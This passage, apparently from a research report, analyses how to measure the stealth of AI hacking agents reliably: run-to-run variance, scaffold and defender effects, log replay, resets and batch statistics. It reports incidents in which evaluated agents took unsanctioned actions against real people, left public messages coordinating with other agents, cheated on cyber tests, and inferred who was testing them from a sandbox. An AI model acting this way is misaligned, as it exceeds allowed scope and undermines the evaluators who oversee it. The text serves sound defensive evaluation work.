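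Very different attacks can also get the same verdict every time. Gemini's first successful break-in came at turn 4.0 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 turns, even though its full runs followed 48 different sequences. If a monitoring rule reliably caught that first break-in, nearly every run that got that far would count as detected, whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Repeated runs in StealthBench

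StealthBench comes closer to measuring stealth than Erdem's test, and it also includes repeated runs with the same model, task and prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded safely in six of ten runs on a task involving a project-management site, and in seven of ten on a task involving a staff directory.

Its results on most other tasks did not vary between runs. It succeeded safely in every run on five tasks and in none on seven. (These counts come from Dawson and Wood's table, whose figures add up to the model's total of 63 safe successes. Their text gives six and five, which is inconsistent with that total.) Across all eight models and 14 tasks, 74 of the 112 model-task combinations had a safe success rate of either 0% or 100%.

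The 74 uniform results make the agents look more regular than they probably are. Four of the tasks had no safe success by any model, and in another every run was a safe success. Those five tasks account for 40 of the 74. On the other nine tasks, 38 of 72 model-task combinations were mixed. Many combinations had only five runs, and a model with a true safe success rate of 80% would succeed safely in all five about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). One of the results at 0% comes from a single run.

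Some of Opus's four other runs on the project-management task may have failed without being detected. So the mixed results are direct evidence that the benchmark's verdict on an agent can change from run to run, but only indirect evidence about detection.

A single command can determine whether a run passes or fails. In one run of the project-management task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the hidden string by creating a new project, which the panel's guidelines allow. It then altered an existing project, and the run failed. It might well have passed if it had stopped one step earlier.

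Dawson and Wood suggest, only as a possible explanation, that path dependence makes the same model careful in one run and reckless in the next. They argue that once an agent has settled on a technique, it tends to improve that technique and seldom reconsiders whether it is too risky. The first workable idea would then decide much of the outcome. This is plausible, and it fits what Erdem found about first moves. But it is based on eight reckless runs that Dawson and Wood chose because the models had written out their reasoning. They did not compare these runs with careful runs by the same models, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice.

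A tester could check whether path dependence matters by saving the state of a run just before the agent commits to a technique and again just after, then restarting many times from each point. If it does matter, restarts from the later point should agree with each other much more often than restarts from the earlier one.

### What the scaffold adds

Many of the scaffold's rules exist for convenience or to save money, and some of them could alter how visible the agent is.

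One such rule is context trimming, which removes older messages from the model's input to keep it short. Erdem's scaffold sent the three cloud models their instructions, the first message and the last ten messages (about five exchanges). The fourth model, qwen, ran locally and saw the whole history. An agent that no longer sees the result of an earlier scan may repeat it, and every repeat gives the defenders another chance to detect the agent. Erdem's abstract links password reuse to longer histories, but history length can't fully explain it, because GPT-4o-mini reused passwords in 49 runs while Claude and Gemini, whose histories were trimmed the same way, never did. GPT-4o-mini also went to the file server first far more often than those two models.

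Time limits can also affect stealth. StealthBench stopped any command after 30 seconds, but some of its targets required a 60-second wait once an agent had sent too many requests. Dawson and Wood note that this made it awkward for an agent to wait as required and may have encouraged it to look for workarounds. The careful solution never required waiting, so the limit affected only agents that had already sent too many requests. Still, the same model might have had a better stealth score under a longer limit.

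Erdem's scaffold used a retry prompt to direct a model to the next phase if it spent three turns in a row attacking the same service. The prompt keeps an agent from getting stuck, and it probably raised the success rate. On a monitored network, it would also send the agent to new services sooner and expose it to more sensors.

The step budget may be the most important of these rules for stealth, because it limits how many visible actions an agent can take. GPT-4o-mini used all 25 of its turns in 72 of 100 runs. In 49 of those 72, it had already broken into all three services and kept exploring. Suppose an agent reaches its goal after 10 visible actions but continues until it has taken 25. At d = 0.05, its chance of detection rises from 40% to 72% (1 − 0.95^25). A scaffold that stopped the run at the goal would make the same model look much stealthier. In 52 runs, by contrast, qwen declared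 the attack complete before it had broken into all three services. A scaffold that rejected these early declarations would probably increase both its successes and its exposure.

### How large the scaffold's effect is

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports that a good match of scaffold and model makes a difference of up to 2.6 times, the largest published figure for security agents. The figure comes from 20-minute matches in which two teams defend their own servers and try to steal hidden strings from each other's. In each match, the scaffold CAI with the model alias1 played against a different scaffold with a different model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's Codex with a version of GPT-5. CAI with alias1 scored 751 points, more than 2.6 times as many as the next best agent.

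This comparison favors CAI because its 751 points are its best result from four matches, while each rival played only once. Claude Code and Codex each took 42.6% of the points in their own match, which leaves 57.4% for CAI, or about 1.35 times as many. The model and the scaffold also changed together, so we can't tell which made the difference. The matches covered just two servers, both rated very easy. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues had run a separate contest on ten servers in which alias1 and GPT-5 both used the CAI scaffold, and these were the only two that alias1 won. So alias1 may have been good at those two servers under any scaffold. The researchers all work at Alias Robotics, which makes both CAI and alias1. The scoring rewards stolen strings and working servers, with no points for going unnoticed. The contests are decent evidence that complete agents can differ a great deal, but they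 don't isolate the scaffold's effect or measure stealth.

Separating the model's influence from the scaffold's requires testing every model with every version of the scaffold. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) did this for scientific work. Its coding agents had to estimate the distance of galaxies (as redshift) from images, answer astronomy questions, recognise stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and predict how RNA molecules fold. They had access to published specialist models for these tasks and had to work out how to run them. The researchers varied how much the agent knew about the specialist model, how it kept its reasoning, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, how much time it had, and which of three language models it used. Each of the 432 resulting configurations attempted each of the four tasks five times, for 8,640 runs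 in total.

About 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration, and the other 46% was between configurations. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance between groups of runs, was therefore roughly 0.46. These figures cover three of the four tasks and only runs that made a genuine attempt. Among all completed runs, the run-to-run share was about 61%. So when two single runs with different configurations get different scores, more than half of the squared difference is typically due to chance.

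The 54% may be too low. With only five runs per configuration, the averages would differ somewhat by chance, and a simple split of the variance counts those differences as effects of the configuration. If the configurations had no effect, such a split would still attribute about a fifth of the variance to them.

The 54% figure depends on the tasks and on how widely the researchers varied the configurations, so a tester can't assume it applies to intrusion agents. Repeated runs agreed closely on the DNA task and much less on the galaxy task, where more than half of the completed runs failed to beat a trivial answer by a useful margin. A yes/no verdict is also noisier than a graded score. If three scaffolds had detection rates (p) of 20%, 50% and 80%, the variance of the verdicts within each scaffold, p(1 − p), would average 0.19, and the total variance would be 0.25. Differences between runs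 of the same scaffold would therefore account for 76% of the variance, even though the scaffolds' detection rates are very far apart.

The way the settings interacted transfers more easily. Wiedmann and colleagues measured each setting's effect as the gap between its best and worst average scores, divided by the standard deviation between repeated runs. The amount of information had the largest effect on each of the three tasks, between 1.5 and 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 for the choice of language model and at most 0.3 for the time limit. But extra time helped the large model and lowered the average scores of the small and medium ones, even though more of their runs finished. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more than information. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of a scaffold change on one model and subtract it from another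 model's results.

Asking an agent more firmly to check its work raised the share of runs that compared the answer with reference data only from 19% to 22%, while giving it a dedicated checking tool roughly tripled that share. No one has measured whether an instruction to stay unnoticed would have as little effect. Until someone does, stealth scores from a prompt with such an instruction and from a prompt without it, as in StealthBench, should be treated as results for two different agents.

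### A new scaffold is a new condition

A change of scaffold can change p, so runs with a second scaffold can't be counted as extra runs with the first. Suppose defenders catch an agent in 20% of runs with scaffold A and 60% with scaffold B. Ten runs with each would give a pooled rate of 40% on average, which is wrong for both scaffolds. Fifteen runs with A and five with B would give 30% on average, because the pooled rate depends on how the tester divides the runs.

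Pooling runs from different scaffolds also overstates how much is known. Two hundred runs split between two scaffolds can give a fairly precise detection rate for each, but they provide only two data points for predicting how the model would behave with a third. Evaluators who want to know how much stealth depends on the scaffold should test several scaffolds, run each several times, and report the results for each. Reporting only the quietest scaffold creates a separate problem, selection bias.

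Small technical choices can create a new condition. When Dawson and Wood first ran GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, a content filter interfered and 50 of 70 runs ended without a single command. They then used OpenAI's own interface with an access key for approved security work and obtained 69 usable runs. They also had to turn off the model's reasoning to make its tools work. Its safe success rate of 34.8% therefore applies to GPT-5.6 Sol with that key and with reasoning off, and the model might do better or worse with reasoning on.

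Retries within a run are part of the scaffold's normal behaviour. If a scaffold lets the agent try three times without a network reset between tries, the three tries count as one run. An alert from the first try counts against the agent, even if the third try reaches the goal without triggering an alert.

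## Variation that comes from the defenders and the test network

Even if an agent repeated a run command for command, the verdict could change because the sensors, rules, triage and network also vary. A stealth score can therefore rise or fall from one week to the next with no change in the agent.

### How the same actions get different verdicts

Background traffic can determine whether anyone opens an alert about the agent. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security operations centres in which analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, with about 0.01% linked to real attacks. Suppose the agent triggers one alert during a run, and the team has time to open 50 alerts, which it picks at random. The team has an 83% chance of opening the agent's alert on a quiet day with 60 alerts in the queue, and a 25% chance on a busy day with 200.

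Logs can also arrive too late for the defender to use. The AI defender in Zheng and Zhu's *ZERO-APT* (2026) reads one minute of Windows event records in each round of a test. They note that a short window may miss late events. If the log collector falls behind, the defender can overlook an action that it would have recognised in a run where the logs arrived on time.

Alerts are hard to match to actions when a product groups them to save analysts' time. Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial EDR product, reports hits on some of its rules only once per process per hour, with the time of the first hit. Prinos and Brush compared two such rules with the attacker's own log. Neither rule had a recorded block within 60 seconds of a matching action, and the median delays were between 8 and 24 minutes. A tester who matches alerts to actions within one minute would conclude that these rules never caught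 the attacker. A longer window risks the opposite error of counting false alarms as detections, because one of the two rules fired 55 times, mostly on routine Windows activity.

Some interventions do not appear in the product's own records. The attacker's log contained 15 actions that the product had apparently stopped, and the researchers found no matching block in the product's records for two of them. Fifteen actions are too few to reliably estimate how often records are missing, but the two missing records are a good reason to keep the agent's command log as a cross-check.

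Vendors also change their detection through the cloud, sometimes during a test. Prinos and Brush turned off Microsoft's cloud-delivered protection for that reason, but the product's behaviour still changed.

### A commercial EDR product that changed during a test

Prinos and Brush wanted to compare AI agents that configure a company's defences. For the attacks, they used NodeZero, an automated penetration tester sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. Over nine days, NodeZero ran 20 attacks on a network of seven Windows machines and one Linux machine while Defender XDR monitored the network. Four were baselines, with none of the optional protection policies turned on. Defender's automated response stayed at its default setting throughout, so it could cut off a user account without human approval.

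In the baseline on 18 May, the automated response logged 111 containment events. In the baseline on 20 May, with the same network and settings, it logged 991, or 8.9 times as many. During the same period it began to use types of block that had not appeared before. (The paper's results table lists the 991 under the first pair of experiments and the 111 under the second, so the direction of the change is unclear.)

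The product may not have caused all of that gap. Each baseline was a single attack, and NodeZero varies its route and timing between attacks. Alerts left over from earlier attacks probably contributed too, because they raise a machine's risk score and make the product respond sooner. In early trials, these alerts led the product to shut down several attacks in a row before they had produced much data. The researchers began clearing the alerts fully between runs only after the second pair of experiments, and the two later baselines had 2 and 71 containment events.

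However, clearing the old alerts did not make the product consistent. In the fourth pair, one AI agent proposed only to disable a protection that was already off, so the baseline configuration did not change. The next attack led to 924 containment events, compared with 71 in the baseline. This 13-fold difference between two attacks with the same settings, after the clean-up was in place, is arguably stronger evidence than the 8.9-fold change the paper emphasises.

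How much this variation affects a stealth score depends on what counts as detection. In all four baselines, the product flagged at least 95.7% of the events the researchers analysed, so if any alert counts, the attacker was detected every time, whether the product logged 2 containment events or 991. If detection requires a response that stops the attack, the same attacker could fail one day and succeed two days later.

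The automated response also depended on which account the attacker used. The product contained essentially only the user account through which NodeZero had first entered. Prinos and Brush suggest that a different entry account might have changed their results. If a language-model agent picks its own route, a random choice of account could therefore determine whether the product intervenes.

Prinos and Brush recommend counting blocks from configured policies separately from those the product makes on its own. Across their eight trials, the share the product made on its own ranged from 28.6% to 100%. They warn that a single baseline may no longer be representative after a few attacks, and advise researchers to vary the product's automation settings and the accounts involved. Turning off the automated response would remove much of the variation, but the results would then apply less well to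 companies that leave it on.

### Triage that judges the same alert differently

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares ways of organising an AI system's investigation of an alert, using the same alerts, available records and language model (GPT-4.1) for each. The 1,247 alerts come from a four-day recording of a simulated network under attack, and 225 of them concern the attack.

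The best of five existing approaches, a single pass with a few searches, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst, in which the model writes questions to check its decision and then revises it, missed 70.2%. The researchers' own system, AIDA, has one agent propose a verdict, a second challenge it and a third decide, and it missed 3.1%. The researchers adjusted AIDA's prompts using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have improved its result. But AIDA also missed only one of 20 attack alerts in a recording of a different attack.

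The choice of language model can matter more than the choice of method. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, AIDA missed none with Gemma4 31B and about 91% with Llama 3.1 8B. But more than a third of the alerts it escalated with Gemma were harmless.

With these miss rates, changing only the triage method can move an agent's stealth score by tens of points. If a run triggers exactly one alert and nothing else can expose the agent, it goes undetected 70%, 40% or 3% of the time, depending on the triage method. If a run triggers three alerts and the decisions on them are independent, the chance that triage dismisses all three is 35% at the highest miss rate (0.702³), 7% at 40.4%, and close to zero at 3.1%.

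The effect is largest for quiet runs. Even the worst of the five approaches escalated 67 of the 225 attack alerts, so all five would have noticed this attack if one escalation is enough to notice it. It is also doubtful that an approach's mistakes on different alerts are independent, since a single rule about web-server errors produced 187 of the attack alerts. An approach that misjudges one of those 187 may misjudge most of the others.

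The study compares methods but can't show how much one method varies between attempts, because it ran each of the five approaches only once on each of the 1,247 alerts, for a total of 6,235 investigations. Some results suggest that repeats would disagree. Self-Refine, which reviews its own decision before finishing, reversed 95 decisions, 74 of them without having retrieved any new record, and most of the 95 reversals turned a correct decision into a wrong one. These figures don't give the rate at which repeats would disagree, because reconsidering a decision is different from making a fresh attempt. Another approach, Self-Consistency, investigates each alert three times and takes a majority vote. Comparing its three votes would give that rate directly.

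Late or missing logs may add to the disagreement. ReAct, an approach that searches step by step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Part of this gap may be because alerts with few related records are harder to judge. But a system that treats an empty result as evidence that an alert is harmless could also dismiss an alert that it would have escalated once a late log arrived.

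Human analysts presumably vary too, both from one another and between the start and end of a shift. A tester can measure this by giving several analysts the same alerts in shuffled order, and giving each analyst some of the alerts again a few weeks later.

### Tests with AI defenders

An AI defender is itself a language-model agent, so its choices vary between runs just as the intruder's do. Zheng and Zhu tested the same attacker against three levels of AI defender, with a stated 20 runs on each of five scenarios per level:

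| Defender level | Logs | Detection rules | Briefing on the attacker | Attack success | Rounds with a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Attack mixed with normal activity | None | No | 94% | 3.3% |
| Medium | Attack activity only | Four | No | 77% | 31.4% |
| High | Attack activity only | Four | Yes | 52% | 49.1% |

Moving from low to medium both removes the background activity and adds the rules, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. Real defenders also never have logs that contain only the attack.

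The success rates are a poor measure of stealth because a detection does not end the run. If a judge, also a language model, finds the defender's evidence convincing, the attacker loses that round's gains and tries something else. The paper describes one successful run in which the defender detected the attacker in two of the four rounds. With a 31.4% chance of detection per round, an attacker would be detected at least once in 78% of four-round runs if the rounds were independent (1 − 0.686⁴). The attacker therefore probably succeeds undetected against the medium defender in far fewer than 77% of runs.

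The number of runs is also in doubt. In the paper's main comparison, the attacker succeeded in 79 of 100 runs and a rival system, Aurora, in 22 of 100. The paper reports a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the two systems were equally good, of χ² = 16.43, with an effect size φ of 0.74. Since φ² = χ²/n, the total number of runs is 16.43 / 0.74² = 30, or 15 per system. The reported counts from 100 runs per system would give a χ² of about 63. The tests may come from an earlier, smaller batch, but the published p-values deserve little trust until someone explains the mismatch. Even with 15 runs per level, the drop from 94% to 52% would be hard to attribute to luck. If 22 successes were split at random between two batches of 15, a split at least as uneven as 14 and 8 would occur about 3.5% of the time.

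*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has a more serious shortage of runs. On its two most realistic networks, it reports one session for each combination of network and defender model. These are the results on a simulated company network where the attacker found 13 machines:

| Defender | Machines taken over | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| None, first session | 6 | 5 h 4 min |
| None, second session | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
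| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| alias2-mini, a smaller model | 11 | 4 h 45 min |

The paper credits the Opus defender with reducing the number of compromised machines from 11 to 6, but the attacker also stopped at 6 in one session without a defender, because workstations crashed. The sessions without a defender were also used to try out different attacker set-ups, so they may not be exact repeats. The attack's longer duration against Opus is better evidence that the defender made a difference, because Opus changed the domain's passwords and the attacker had to recover a new one from the monitoring system's records.

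On the second network, which had about 15 machines, the attacker took over none with either defender. Without a defender, it took over the whole network, but needed about 48 hours over several sessions. It took over three machines in the first session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes. The sessions with a defender lasted less than seven hours, so three machines is a fairer baseline than the whole network. The smaller model's defense may not be why the attacker took over no machines in that session. The model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls under attack, and the paper attributes the attacker's failure mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

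Speed comparisons based on single sessions are also unreliable. The paper claims that alias2-mini detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than Opus did, but the times it gives, about 20 minutes for alias2-mini and about two hours for Opus, differ by a factor of six. Repeating either session could change that factor considerably.

The 20 runs by Balassone and colleagues have the same limitation, with one run for each combination of hacking-group profile, network and defender model. The choice of network clearly mattered. All ten runs on the company network ended in compromise, and none of the ten on the military network did. If the network made no difference and the ten compromises were spread at random over the 20 runs, the chance of all ten falling on the company network would be 1 in 184,756.

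The same results don't show which profile is the most effective, because every profile had two compromises in four runs. Detection varied between runs, but with one run per combination, a difference between profiles can't be distinguished from chance. Suppose all five profiles had the same 50% chance of detection. One run of each would give a mixture of detected and undetected runs 94% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵), and a reader could easily mistake that mixture for a difference in skill.

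### Replaying one recorded run

A tester can isolate the defence's share of the variation by keeping the attack fixed. The tester saves the raw logs and network traffic from one run, then restores the detection stack to its starting state, feeds in the recording, and notes the verdict. The tester repeats this replay many times, restoring the stack before each one. The agent takes no part in the replays, so any spread in the verdicts comes from the defence.

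ALERT-BENCH, the triage study's benchmark, already does much of this. It feeds recorded logs into Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, in time order and with their original timestamps. Running one triage method on the same alerts 20 times would turn the benchmark into a replay test of triage.

Agreement in 20 replays is not proof of a consistent defence. If the defence departs from its usual verdict in one replay out of ten, all 20 replays will still give the usual verdict 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A very noisy run may also get the same verdict every time even if the defence is erratic in closer cases, so the tester should replay several different runs. In this invented example, q is the share of replays that end in detection:

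| Recorded run | Detections in 20 replays | q | q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| C | 6 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 0.5 | 0.105 |

The overall detection rate is 50%, so the total variance of a verdict is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The part that comes from the defence is the average of q(1 − q), which is 0.105, or 42% of the total. The other 58% comes from differences between the recorded runs. Four recordings are too few for a precise split, and more replays of the same four would not fix that.

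Replay works best for the parts of the detection stack that read logs. EDR software watches programs as they run, so replaying logs can't test it. The tester could run the agent's saved commands again on a reset network, but this brings back some variation from the network. The replay should also run at the original speed, because rules that count events per minute would react differently to a sped-up recording. If the stack queries a vendor's cloud service, the replay may give a different result because the vendor has learned about one of the agent's files since the original run.

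A recording also can't react to the defenders. If the defence cuts off an account during a replay, the recorded attacker keeps trying to use it, although a live agent would have had to stop or find another way. ZERO-APT's attacker changes its plan after a detection, and the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* found a new password in records of the defender's own commands. A recording made without those defenders would contain neither response. Replay can therefore show how reliably the defence reaches its first response, but a live attack might have gone differently after that point. To include the attacker's reactions, the tester has to save the state of the whole network at a chosen moment and restart the live agent and defenders from there many times. The spread in those results combines the effects of the agent's choices and the defenders' choices.

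## Keeping runs comparable and independent

Replaying a recording holds the attack still on purpose. In an ordinary series of runs the agent is free to vary, and the tester has to hold everything else still and keep one run from affecting the next. The work goes in this order:

1. Before the first run, fix the versions of the model, the scaffold and the detection rules.
2. Write the rule for which runs to exclude.
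3. Draw up a random running order that mixes the models and any other conditions.
4. Before each run, reset the hosts, the logs, the detector's memory and the agent's storage.
5. During each run, record the time and the state of the software.

### Fixing the versions and recording them

A model's commercial name does not always identify a version. Erdem requested Anthropic's model by a name that included a release date, but "gpt-4o-mini" is undated, and a provider can point an undated name at a newer model. He also warns that providers update hosted models in ways users cannot see. Using a dated name reduces the risk. Running a fixed reference scenario a few times at the start and end of the series may reveal a large change but will miss a small one.

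Detection rules need the same treatment. If the vendor controls them through the cloud, the tester can only record the version and date of each run and spread the conditions evenly over time. This was the case with the EDR product whose behaviour changed during Prinos and Brush's tests.

The record should contain what the software did, which may differ from what the tester meant it to do. Erdem found his missing temperature setting only when he audited his source code, but a log of each request as sent would have shown it in the first run. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had let agents use the internet on a coding benchmark while other evaluators had not. It discovered this by reading the others' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred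 set-up. Microsoft (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale, in which two colleagues run the same evaluation on different machines and get different scores.

Good records also help when someone finds a fault months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that buyers ask an evaluator whether it could identify the runs that used the faulty configuration. To do this for a stealth test, the evaluator needs to store each run's exact prompt, model and scaffold versions, rule set, disk images, start and end times, and all error codes.

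### Resetting everything that stores information

Erdem built a new target for each batch of runs rather than for each run. Even a new target for every run, at the same address, would not have cleared the cache left by earlier runs, because the attack tool, which looks for database flaws in web applications, stores its results on the attacker's machine in a folder for each target address. Claude and qwen attacked one address, and Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked another. Every qwen run therefore started with results that a Claude run had collected, and every GPT-4o-mini run started with results from a Gemini run. If a monitoring system had been in place, the two runs that started with an empty cache might have been noisier than the rest, and they were Claude and Gemini runs only because those models were tested first.

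AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one run affecting later runs in a way that restoring the test network would not have prevented. In the July 2026 evaluation where some agents acted against real people, the institute tested seven models on two ranges and allowed them open internet access. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used these, so their runs had help that earlier runs did not.

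Ten runs included unsanctioned actions. One was by GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is 21% of that model's 43 runs. If some of those nine built on what an earlier run had left behind, they are not independent evidence of how often the model behaves this way, and the 21% is less certain than it would be if the runs were independent.

AISI describes assessing these agents simultaneously. Parallel runs each need their own networks, accounts and storage, because a reset afterwards can't prevent them from affecting each other while they are running. Internet access needs limits too. CAISI now limits agents' access in cyber evaluations to installing software packages and visiting a list of approved sites. If an approved site accepts uploads, one run could still leave material there for another to find. SC Media recounts an incident in which a model published a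 malicious package to a public registry during a test. Where the scenario permits, approved sites should allow only downloads.

Agents can also learn from traces left by accident. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on the institute's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

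On the defenders' side, the tester should archive the alerts from each run and then clear them, to avoid the carry-over that Prinos and Brush ran into. Some detectors learn what normal activity looks like, and one that has just lost this knowledge may flag everything or nothing, so it is better to train the detector once, save its state and restore that state before every run. An AI defender's notes and conversation history also need resetting.

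Human analysts can't be reset between runs, so one who has watched three intrusions on a network will probably recognise the fourth sooner. A large test can use different analysts for different runs, while a small one can at least spread each analyst's shifts over all the conditions so that experience doesn't favour one agent.

The tester can check a reset by leaving a harmless marker, such as a file with a unique name, everywhere a run can write, and then searching for the markers after the reset. The tester should also check that the sensors still work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a modern model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Similarly, a detection rate of 0% may mean that the sensors are broken. Before each batch, the tester can trigger a test event that the stack should always report, and postpone the batch if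 no alert appears.

To study an agent that learns from its earlier attempts, as a persistent intruder would, a tester can keep the agent's storage within a series of attempts and reset everything between series. Each series then counts as one observation, however many attempts it contains.

### Mixing the order of runs

Erdem made all 100 Claude runs overnight and all 100 qwen runs the next morning. He then set up a new machine and ran Gemini for 12 hours and GPT-4o-mini for 21. Any difference between Claude and Gemini could come from the model, the machine or the day. He marks the comparisons across machines in his results, but he still can't separate these causes.

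Suppose two agents are equally stealthy, and an update to the detection rules halfway through the test raises the detection rate for both from 30% to 50%. If agent A makes all its runs before the update and agent B makes all its runs after it, B looks 20 percentage points worse. If each agent makes half its runs before the update and half after, both average 40%.

Randomised blocks spread each condition's runs across the test period without repeating a fixed order. Each block contains one run of every condition, in an order drawn at random for that block. With four models and 20 runs each, the tester makes 20 blocks of four runs and writes out the whole schedule before the first run. Strict alternation (A, B, A, B) would also spread the runs evenly, but B would always follow A and be exposed to whatever A left behind. A nightly update or a shift change might also keep coinciding with the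 same agent's runs. A fully random order avoids those patterns but can put most of A's runs early by luck.

Interleaving would have reduced the outage's effect on Erdem's study, even though the outage affected only Anthropic's model. The four batches took about 46 hours of running time, including seven for Claude's batch. If Claude's 100 runs had been spread evenly across the 46 hours, about 15 of them would have fallen in those seven hours (7/46 = 15%).

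### An outage that looked like refusals

Erdem's scaffold gave most error messages from Anthropic's servers the same label as a refusal by the model. In the first two turns of a run, it responded to that label by reminding the model that the test was authorised, and from the third turn on, it ended the run. During the seven hours of Claude's runs, 91 of 1,135 requests failed because the servers were overloaded, and 42 of the 100 runs contained at least one failed request. An early draft of the paper reported those 42 runs as a 42% refusal rate.

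When Erdem reread the full logs, he found that all 91 entries contained the same overload message and that Claude had never refused. The timing also fits an outage. Failed requests came back after half a second on average, while real answers took 2.2 to 5.0 seconds. Under the same instructions, Claude carried out four turns of the attack in one run before the fifth request failed.

The outage also explains why Claude's success rate against the web application fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. If the order of runs made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about one comparison in 500 (p = 0.002), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude failed against the web application in eight runs in the first half and 23 in the second, and all 31 were among the 39 runs that the outage cut short. The 58 runs without a server error broke into all three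 services, in both halves.

Claude fully succeeded in all 61 runs that were not truncated, but counting the truncated runs as failures lowers its full success rate to 61%, well below Gemini's 85%. Erdem argues that the outage does not bias the rate because it had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. He is right about the cause, but his argument works only if the truncated runs are excluded, and his 61% includes them. Elsewhere in the paper, he accepts that the published rate is lower than the model itself would produce.

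In a stealth test, the same outage would make the agent look stealthier if the tester counted the truncated runs as ordinary undetected ones. The 32 worst-affected runs lasted about three turns on average, and the successful runs lasted about 16. If the defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the agent in each turn, they would detect it in 14% of three-turn runs (1 − 0.95³) and 56% of 16-turn runs (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

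### Deciding which runs to leave out

Removing a crashed run is safe if the crash would have happened regardless of what the agent did and whether anyone had noticed the agent. This is usually true when the model server was overloaded, but may not be when the connection was lost. If EDR cuts the agent's machine off the network, the scaffold may record only a timeout, so a rule that discards timeouts would discard runs in which the agent was detected.

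Suppose an agent makes 20 runs. The defenders detect it in six, it stays undetected to the end in eight, and the scaffold loses contact with it in the other six for unknown reasons.

| Treatment of the six lost runs | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Left out | 6/14 = 43% |
| Counted as detected | 12/20 = 60% |
| Counted as undetected | 6/20 = 30% |

A report should give the result both with the doubtful runs left out and with them counted. If the logs show that the defence caused a crash, the run counts as a detection under any definition that includes a block. If the cause is unknown, the report should count the runs first as detections and then as non-detections, as in the table. With six lost runs, the exclusion rule matters more than most other choices in the test, whereas with only one the three figures would have been 43%, 47% and 40%, and few readers would mind which was used.

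The wording of an exclusion rule can accidentally make it depend on a run's outcome. Ten of Erdem's Claude runs had only occasional server errors. He classed the three that broke into everything as successes and the seven that fell short of full success as truncated. These labels are accurate, but a tester who excluded truncated runs would drop failures and keep successes among runs with the same fault. A rule based on the fault alone would drop all 42 runs with an error. Here the success rate is 100% under either rule (61 of 61 if truncated runs are excluded, 58 of 58 if all runs with an error are), but with a less successful model, excluding only the truncated runs would inflate it.

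The person who applies the rule should see the error logs and the timing but not the detection verdict. Replacement runs should go into later blocks at random places, because reruns clustered at the end would take place under different conditions. The tester should also keep the logs of excluded runs. Erdem's software automatically deleted any run in which every request had failed and retried it up to three times. It did not delete the overloaded runs, so he could still check their logs and correct his mistake.

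Evaluators also need to decide how to handle runs in which the agent breaks the rules of the test. CAISI suggests finding and discarding these runs if they are rare, and scoring them as failures if they are common. They may be common in cyber tests, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Neither option quite suits a stealth score. An agent that finds the answer in a file left by the test software can stop early and may never meet the defenders. Scoring that run as an undetected failure still lowers the detection rate. Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting rule-breaking runs separately and calculating the detection rate with and without them.

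A misconfigured prompt is a different problem because it is the tester's error. In some runs of AISI's July evaluation, the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Those runs measured a different condition, so they belong in a separate group even if their results look similar.

### How much information a batch contains

Even after careful resets, runs from the same batch tend to resemble each other, because they share a server load, a version of the rules or an analyst on shift. With batches as the groups of runs, the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong the resemblance is:

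ρ = variance between batches / (variance between batches + variance within batches).

If ρ is 0, runs from the same batch are no more alike than runs from different batches, and if ρ is 1, every run in a batch has the same result. For an agent with an average detection rate of 50%, the total variance of a yes/no verdict is 0.25. A ρ of 0.2 then means that detection rates vary between batches with a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. For example, half the batches might have a rate of 28% and the other half 72%.

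Correlated runs carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If one verdict has the variance σ², the sum of m independent verdicts has the variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs in the batch, for a total of mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For 50 runs in five batches of ten with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and 50/2.8 is about 18. Other ways of dividing the same 50 runs give very different results:

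| Arrangement of 50 runs | Design effect at ρ = 0.2 | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 batches of 1 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 25 batches of 2 | 1.2 | 42 |
| 10 batches of 5 | 1.8 | 28 |
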